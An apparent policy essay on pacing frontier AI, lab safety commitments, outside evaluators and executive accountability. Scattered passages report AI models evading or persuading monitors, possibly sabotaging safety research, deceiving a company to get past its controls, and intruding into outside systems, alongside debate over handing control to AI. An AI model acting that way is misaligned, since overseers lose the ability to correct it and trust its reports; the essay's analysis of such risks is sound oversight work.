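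In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that compute caps are, on balance, as good as waiting periods before deployment or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period matters most later, when AI does more of the research. They would combine the two but would settle for whichever is more politically feasible. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger prefers to restrict internal deployment.

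### Can safeguards set the pace?

Amodei's capability thresholds, Altman and Greg Brockman's rising limits, and OpenAI's safety cases all depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is safe enough.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that researchers do not know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while the company pressed them to approve, so dangerous models would probably go ahead "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks safety-case-based pacing would stop companies too late. They should slow down well before models become dangerous, because slowing down may be harder than expected, and because a thief could steal an almost dangerous model, or the recipe for it, from a company that had obeyed every rule.

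Instead, Westover would have the government impose a crude limit now, such as forbidding companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research. Amodei objects that crude limits give companies no reason to become safer. Westover's colleagues had some sympathy for this objection. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had described a legal ceiling on risk as its best guess at the ideal regime, because a ceiling rewards safer methods. But it warned that such a regime needs preparation and competent assessors. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, because Amodei's thresholds would be better than a crude limit if assessors were reliable, but a crude limit is harder to game until they are.

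The group's example of a risk ceiling shows how far these plans are from ordinary safety standards. The group supposed that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce it to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. With three leading companies, a 40% ceiling would allow each a risk of roughly 1% a month. For comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

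### Does China have to take part?

Amodei wants an agreement with China, but his plan does not depend on one. He has put the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at 4 to 8 months. It added that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms.

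These estimates of the American lead are close enough that the main dispute is over how much time safety work needs. The United States could just about manage alone if one extra year is enough, but it would need an agreement with China if alignment takes many years, as Lifland believes. Anyone who accepts Amodei's upper figure of two years should also doubt that the American lead is sufficient.

Parrack (2026) suggests in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has around 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A company that had used up its whole lead could then build a new one, equal to nearly 11 months of Chinese progress,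 by working at full speed for a year. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace may not delay companies much, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it had to withhold.

His argument is more reassuring to people who fear that China would win than to people who fear AI itself, because rebuilding the lead means racing again with more dangerous models. It also fails if China steals the models, and Parrack says American companies are not on course to protect themselves from a determined state. Better security could therefore extend the lead more than faster research would, which supports Amodei's decision to use part of the training delay to improve security.

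A company that slows down on its own could also make an agreement more likely. Westover notes that slowing down now shows the company is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe. Hassabis takes the international problem most seriously in principle, but he would pause only if everyone else did, which leaves open what Google should do if China refuses. Altman and Brockman propose limits that AI developers would agree on among themselves. Unless Chinese developers also joined, those limits would last only as long as the American lead.

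Altman's older warning about a compute overhang is better supported. The AI Futures Project also worries that if a long international agreement collapsed, it could leave the world with a lot of spare computing power and a very fast takeoff. A long slowdown therefore needs a way to control the chips as well as the research.

### Can AI do the safety research?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned to use AI to do or check some of their safety research. Lifland doubts that such plans will bring a solution within a year or two.

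Asking a model that may be misaligned to solve misalignment is circular. Developers usually answer that they can begin with a model too weak to deceive its supervisors and use it to check a slightly stronger one. That works only if each step is small and the checks catch most mistakes. The AI Futures Project worries that a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself, and it favors waiting periods partly because they delay when a model in use could do so.

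More computing power for safety research would probably help even without a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk from later AI models. When the company moved chips from customers to safety research early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic version. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

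If that result holds, Anthropic could do a lot of good by serving fewer customers, without delaying its next AI model. But Gan's model assumes that more chips reliably produce more safety research, which the critics dispute. Even if he is right, the remaining risk is about 50% in one version and 14% in the other.

It is also hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a fixed share of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25%, on research that they must publish. A company that secretly used that computing power to improve its models would then supply all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. However, the publication requirement might lead researchers to avoid experimenting on the newest production systems, whose code the company would want to protect.

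### Burning the lead

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post from late November, tries to infer Anthropic's plan from its behaviour. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then "burn" its lead over rivals by using the time for safety research instead of further capability. Finally, it would complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that prevents anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AI. Anthropic has not described its strategy this way, and this plan is not what Amodei means by the race to the top.

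CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but begins by defending it. It argues that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and that this is one of the few plans that extend all the way to that goal. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might be the best available. The paper also credits Anthropic with models that show less ordinary misbehavior than OpenAI's, commercial success that brings political influence, and probably some improvement in competitors' practices. More controversially, it suggests that people today are not very moral, which might be a reason to let Anthropic gain power.

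CA23 first objects that the lead is too small, since present conditions suggest that Anthropic will have less than a month to use for safety work. For comparison, OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about two weeks and 11 days. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in 38 days after OpenAI discovered the break-in, so a one-month lead would have been too short to investigate that one incident at the same speed.

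Six months would allow something closer to a complete repair. A company might spend five weeks investigating a problem, three months training a corrected model and another month testing it. That would leave about a month, which is too little time for a second attempt if the correction failed.

These examples assume that people work at today's speed. Anthropic's best reply is that AI would do most of the research by then, and that the company could also move its chips to safety research. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain, assuming it also applies to safety research. The last row below shows the gain if the company moves all its capabilities computing to safety. At Larsen and Dean's example company, this would raise safety's share of computing from 4% to 68%, or 17 times as much.

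| What the company adds | Lead of one month is worth | Lead of six months is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 month of research at today's pace | 6 months |
| Ten times the research labour, from AI | About 3.5 months | About 21 months |
| Ten times the labour and 17 times the computing power | About 13 months | Just over 6 years |

In the last row, even a one-month lead is enough to provide the extra year that Amodei wants, so the short lead alone doesn't make the plan absurd. But the formula describes research in which a test score shows whether an idea has worked. Alignment researchers often lack such a score, and somebody has to decide whether the AI's solution is real. If people could check only twice as much work as they do now, a month would produce about two months' worth of research at today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers the company ran.

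The company would also have to stop at the right moment. A model just below the limit of what the company can control is the most useful for research but also the most able to sabotage it undetected. After years of trying to stay ahead, the company would have to pause while rivals were catching up, and its executives could only guess at the size of their lead because competitors keep their strongest models private.

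For these reasons, the most promising way to get six months is to persuade competitors to slow down too. Amodei's proposed law is meant to do this, and if it worked, Anthropic would not need a large lead.

### Has the race to the top worked?

Amodei's theory predicts that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, and the dates give some support to this.

| Practice | Anthropic | Competitors | Another reason to adopt it |
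|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on written principles | December 2022 | OpenAI published a related method in December 2024 | It also made models more useful |
| Safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and Microsoft, February 2025 | METR's proposal; requests from governments |
| Stronger safeguards against biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI's own framework required them |
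| Access like an employee's for outside evaluators | By August 2026 | OpenAI promised it in September 2026 | The Hugging Face investigation |

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case. OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months, which could reflect imitation or government pressure. That autumn, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its first AI summit, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team and plans for a framework a week before the summit. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Meta and Microsoft waited until February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul, and might otherwise have published later or not at all.

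Government pressure therefore explains the timing better than competition for recruits does. Still, Anthropic may have made the governments' job easier, because once one company has written such a document, it is simpler to ask the others for one and harder for them to say it can't be done. OpenAI would probably have adopted something similar anyway, while the slower companies seem to have needed both an example and a deadline.

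Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent success. Two and a half hours after Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman said he would follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI badly needed to restore trust after the summer and might have granted such access later anyway, but Anthropic probably influenced the timing and terms. The 14-day waiting period is a better test, because a company gives something up by adopting it and no government has asked for it. Altman and Brockman's plan, published the same day, did not include one.

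OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. In August 2026, days after Anthropic said it did not need to pause training, OpenAI paused, and by early September Anthropic had paused some of its own training. Amodei admits that the theory works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead, and this looks like an example.

Competitors copied Anthropic's products as well. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write software on a user's computer. OpenAI had a rival tool by April and Google by June, whereas Google took eight months to follow Anthropic's safety framework. Mowshowitz's main objection is that by competing for the lead, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top on safety. He would not accept that tradeoff, because he thinks the standards at the top are too low and that a company could raise them from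 second place.

He also has a smaller doubt about Amodei's evidence from recruiting. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a responsible practice because they expect the company to like it. Competitors would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. The effect might still be good, but it would reward practices that sound impressive in an interview more than those that reduce risk. Amodei has not published a dated list of the cases he has in mind, so outsiders cannot check how often a competitor changed its behaviour.

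### Who would be in charge afterwards?

If a company builds a superintelligence that does what its makers intend, somebody still has to decide how much authority to give it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks how far the companies' plans amount to letting their own AIs take over the world for good reasons. "Handoverism" means planning to let AI take charge. He thinks most AI leaders know that the public deeply dislikes the idea and that it is not a good solution, but that they have nothing better. In his view, "The Plan is No Plan", and the leaders talk about democracy and hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work something out.

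Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he has heard of is either worse or unstable. If people keep control of many superintelligent systems, those who delegate more to their AIs will outcompete those who delegate less, and people will gradually lose control. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon made a similar observation about the present, that a handover is easy to oppose in principle but organisations keep "giving more of oneself to it" because doing so has benefited them. The only different plan that Mowshowitz considers no more doomed is not to build superintelligence.

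The dispute became public in late November. Axios, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that executives at other companies were attacking a common view inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei rejected the accusation. Mowshowitz considers the Axios framing uncharitable and found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The closest Mowshowitz came to finding contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety framework. He doubts the slide went through the company's full approval process and points out that the words were not Amodei's. Anthropic's Jan Leike has also rejected the idea of handing over power to AI.

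Altman and Brockman also oppose a handover, but the most detailed alternative at OpenAI comes from Boaz Barak. He would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and would keep aligned models far enough ahead that no misaligned model could endanger the world. Barak himself says the industry's current path would not achieve this and would quickly lead to people losing control. His proposal also depends on capping how fast AI advances, but he has no good method for choosing or enforcing the cap.

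Google DeepMind has no fuller answer. Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the world would need great new philosophers to work out what AI means for humanity. He is honest that the problem is unsolved, but by his own forecasts there may be only 5 to 10 years to solve it.

Part of the disagreement is about degree. Anyone who lets an AI write software, as Mowshowitz does, delegates some decisions to it. The danger is in delegating decisions that people can no longer take back. An executive who opposes a handover should be able to say which decisions the company will never automate, and how staff would notice if they could no longer reverse a decision. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have already automated. These reports could show whether companies were giving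 up control before anyone had decided who should be in charge after superintelligence.

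## Have the leaders kept their safety commitments?

Most plans for pacing AI rely on the public trusting a company to do something expensive later, so it helps to know what happened to earlier promises. A company breaks a promise when it acts contrary to what it said. If it announces a change before the original promise applies, it has revised the promise. This is more honest than breaking it, but the public may end up no better protected. Other promises are so vague that no action could break them.

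### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, they wrote that the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Sources told Fortune that the team never received that share.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded and should have been easy to keep, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that summer. To illustrate with invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 100 units and tripled its capacity every year, it could use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units over four years. A team with 20 units each year would get 80, or 2%. If OpenAI meant to spread a single 20 units over the whole period, the share would be 0.5%.

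In August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the pledge it had made a year earlier. But the original pledge was for one research problem. The 2024 version could include content filters and abuse monitoring, which any chatbot company needs, and Altman gave no other figures.

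On the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke its original promise, though it could reply that safety researchers in other teams also use its chips and that the four years run until July 2027. Nobody outside the company can check the reworded promise without the kind of audited accounts that Larsen and Dean propose.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Amodei presented the policy to governments at the first AI summit that November.

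Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The version of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

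Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, published the fullest defence of the change and took significant responsibility for it. He thought the old policy had worked well where the required safeguards were difficult but achievable. For example, it had led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. He expected it to work badly where nobody knew how to meet the standard in time. If a policy required security that could stop a determined government from stealing the model, and no company could build that within a year, Anthropic would have to stop while its rivals carried on, or persuade itself that weaker security was enough. The new policy is meant to remove that temptation by having the company report the danger candidly.

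Aysja Johnson wrote a critical reply, and other readers also thought Anthropic had abandoned a core commitment. The critics' main argument is that people make promises in advance because they expect to be tempted to break them later. Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would have bent its rules is plausible, but it is also a reason to think the original pledge deserved less trust than it received.

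Anthropic publicly announced and explained this change to its promise. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the revision in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility, and defended a separate "frontier compliance framework" on the same grounds. Critics attack that framework for having no binding rules on internal deployment. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period, but it could drop either without breaking its policy.

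The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on its review panel, told the institute that companies plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates OpenAI's position, since it has set conditions for relaxing its safeguards when a rival does, although it judges for itself whether it has met them.

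A safeguard can also fail without a change of policy. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not cover these contractor chats until April 2026. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than ordinary users, which limits the danger, but eleven months is a long time to leave such a gap. Anthropic made the gap public in a risk report that August.

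### Google's and xAI's late documents

In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It said that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short report on 16 April. That August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its safety commitments, and the company said it was honouring them.

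The White House text set no deadline, so Google could argue that a report three weeks late still met the commitment. But people were already using the model by then, and a safety report is most useful before the public starts using a model.

Demis Hassabis was more directly involved in another reversal. Since 2018 Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It openly dropped both promises in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gave up earlier bans on military work, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

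Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, missed a simpler deadline, breaking the promise it made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published only a draft, which applied to future models, and said an updated version would follow within three months. It had announced nothing when that period ended on 10 May, and it published the framework on 20 August. The delay probably did less harm than OpenAI's failure to supply chips, but the breach is clearer because xAI had set a date.

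### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September 2026 promise was also easy to check. He wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Thirty-three days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

The terms of METR's access to Anthropic are more detailed than the promise. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can observe training and see how safeguards operate. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models, because the evaluators also work with its competitors.

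METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a deletion was justified and how much access it had. If Anthropic used these deletions to weaken a conclusion, outsiders would probably find out only if METR told them.

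A month before the terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

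The October terms partly address this. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it for money or operations, and METR now has publication rights that Anthropic cannot veto. But this definition of independence does not cover friendships, and the arrangement still depends on a contract, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR can warn the public about a training run but can't stop it, which is a good reason to want the law that Amodei has proposed.

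Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate models, and Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet.

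Altman made the same promise as Amodei on the same day, but much less is public about what OpenAI has done since. OpenAI had some experience of outside scrutiny before the promise. It had let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and it had taken part with Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. In October, however, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. To judge this promise as they can Anthropic's, outsiders would need to know who has access, to what, and what they may publish.

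| Promise | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of existing computing power for superintelligence alignment | Team reportedly never received it | Probably broken |
| OpenAI, 2024: at least 20% for safety across the company | No figures with the pledge; "safety" undefined | Too vague to check |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Replaced in 2026 with a conditional promise | Revised in the open |
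| Google, 2023: a report for each significant model | Gemini 2.5 Pro's came three weeks late | Met late, with no deadline set |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Withdrawn in 2025 | Revised in the open |
| xAI, 2025: updated framework within three months | Published after six months | Broken, then met late |
| Anthropic, 2026: embedded evaluators | Six METR staff began by October | Kept so far |
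| OpenAI, 2026: embedded evaluators | Few public details | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic, 2026: stop if AI cannot be built safely | Anthropic alone decides | Too vague to break |

In this small sample, companies did better at keeping promises to publish documents, even if late, than promises to give up chips, customers or time. Hosting embedded evaluators falls somewhere in between, since it takes little computing power but can embarrass the company.

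### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

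| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
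| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too large to attribute to a grade boundary. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

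Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so Anthropic could come first with a D+ for the danger its chief executive talks about most. The index also slightly rewards agreement with its publisher. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

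The institute acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that it must assume companies' official reports are true. The index is therefore much better at detecting when a company lacks a framework than when its staff ignore one. For example, the reviewers could not consider the gap in Anthropic's biological filters because Anthropic disclosed it only after they had finished. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in, both of OpenAI's pauses, and the promises about evaluators.

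Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured compliance more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight White House commitments into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

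A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might have excellent security and say nothing about it, since describing the defences could help a thief. OpenAI could also score highly despite failing to supply the Superalignment team as it had pledged, because the White House commitments did not include that pledge. Both scorecards mainly show what companies are willing to disclose, which is only part of keeping a promise.

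### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has used private evidence as well as published documents to review Anthropic's risk reports, which became central to the company's safety policy after the 2026 revision. If the reports are unreliable, Anthropic has put very little in place of its promise to pause.

The record is mixed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research, and Anthropic planned to update the text. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

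In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that second estimate for METR. They agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This is less reassuring about later models, because the risk will rise if the models improve and the safeguards do not.

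The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. According to 春夏冬, METR objected that the benchmark missed some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models had since used in real incidents. The private version of the report gave more examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research higher, than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the omitted details and to test its whole monitoring system by attacking it.

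This review was fairly light. METR's team based it on the internal report alone, without the access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed those terms and said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they had not changed any of their own conclusions. If Anthropic had wanted only praise, it would probably have vetoed the review.

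Two reports in November drew on much more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed that threshold since February, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the two reports are not directly comparable.

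METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a company can keep out of even a critical report. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, and removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders can see where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it shows.

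### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Lobbying also tests a company's sincerity, because it usually happens in private. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal court to act. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

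In June, Amodei had publicly asked for an agency that could block a release over four risks. The draft omitted one of them, automated AI research, and required the government to get a judge's approval to block a model. Its threshold for harm was also high. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and caused no reported damage close to $1 billion, so to block a similar model, officials would have had to convince a court that something far worse was imminent.

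The section on state laws was particularly awkward for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) had reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that the company was lobbying Congress against a measure to stop states from regulating AI. It was also the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, according to KQED. Anthropic answers that the 2025 measure offered no federal rules in exchange. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said the company had accepted since 2024 that Congress could override state safety laws, but only with a very strong national standard.

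In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override state laws.

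Cimino replied that the thresholds came from California law, that the draft left the government's national security powers in place, and that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the risk of abuse does not justify delay. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He added that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that within four days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to revise the text.

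Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, ending with the bill. The others included enormous purchases of computing power, the revised scaling policy, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also cited a letter telling Congress that Claude's intrusions into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which Anthropic later withdrew.

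In a long reply, Amodei called the spending on chips and AI research ordinary business, and conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He then gave his own list of sacrifices Anthropic had made in the past year. It had helped to pass SB 53 and argued for a stronger version, refused to sell to companies based in China, delayed its Mythos model, and blocked requests that might help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that many of these were sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

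The two lists are hard to add up because buying chips and supporting a state law affect safety in such different ways. The bill allows a clearer comparison because Amodei had said publicly what he wanted, and his staff had described a weaker version in private. By 30 November Amodei wanted to leave states much more freedom, a position Mowshowitz strongly supports. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have moved so far without the leak.

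On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said some congressional offices had asked for the language. His account may clear him of deliberately saying one thing and lobbying for another. But in October Anthropic's spokesperson had described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", so the company had endorsed a text that its chief executive says he had not read.

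## Can governments and courts hold executives to account?

Laws written for frontier AI put nearly all of their duties on companies, so anyone who wants to hold an AI executive personally liable has to rely mostly on older law about negligence, deception and directors' duties. When a company breaks one of these AI laws, its shareholders bear the cost of any fine, and its board decides whether anyone loses a job. A personal duty lets a regulator or court punish the executive directly, with a fine, a ban from the industry or, for a crime, prison.

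### What the AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe the company's internal governance but doesn't have to name anyone responsible for safety.

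SB 53 makes the rules in a company's own framework legally binding. The company can still change them, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It also has a reason to promise less, because the state can fine it for breaking a strict rule but not for leaving that rule out.

Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused nothing on that scale, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. According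 to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and lawmakers have already removed its only provision on individual responsibility. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in December 2025. It required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the March 2026 amendments dropped all three provisions. Under the final version,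 the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, each company only has to name three points of contact to answer the regulator's questions, rather than senior personnel responsible for compliance.

New York could still impose a personal duty on executives without passing a new law. The RAISE Act puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge and gives it broad power to write further rules. The department already makes the chief executives of banks and insurers sign an annual statement about their companies' compliance with its cybersecurity rules.

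The European Union comes closest to assigning responsibility to individual executives. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. Under the code, a company should make particular executives responsible for the risks their work creates. It should also have those risks monitored by another executive who does not run research or products. Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI, does not seem to qualify for the monitoring role, though OpenAI could give it to someone else. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

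| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Named individuals | None | Points of contact | Executives responsible for risk, under the code |
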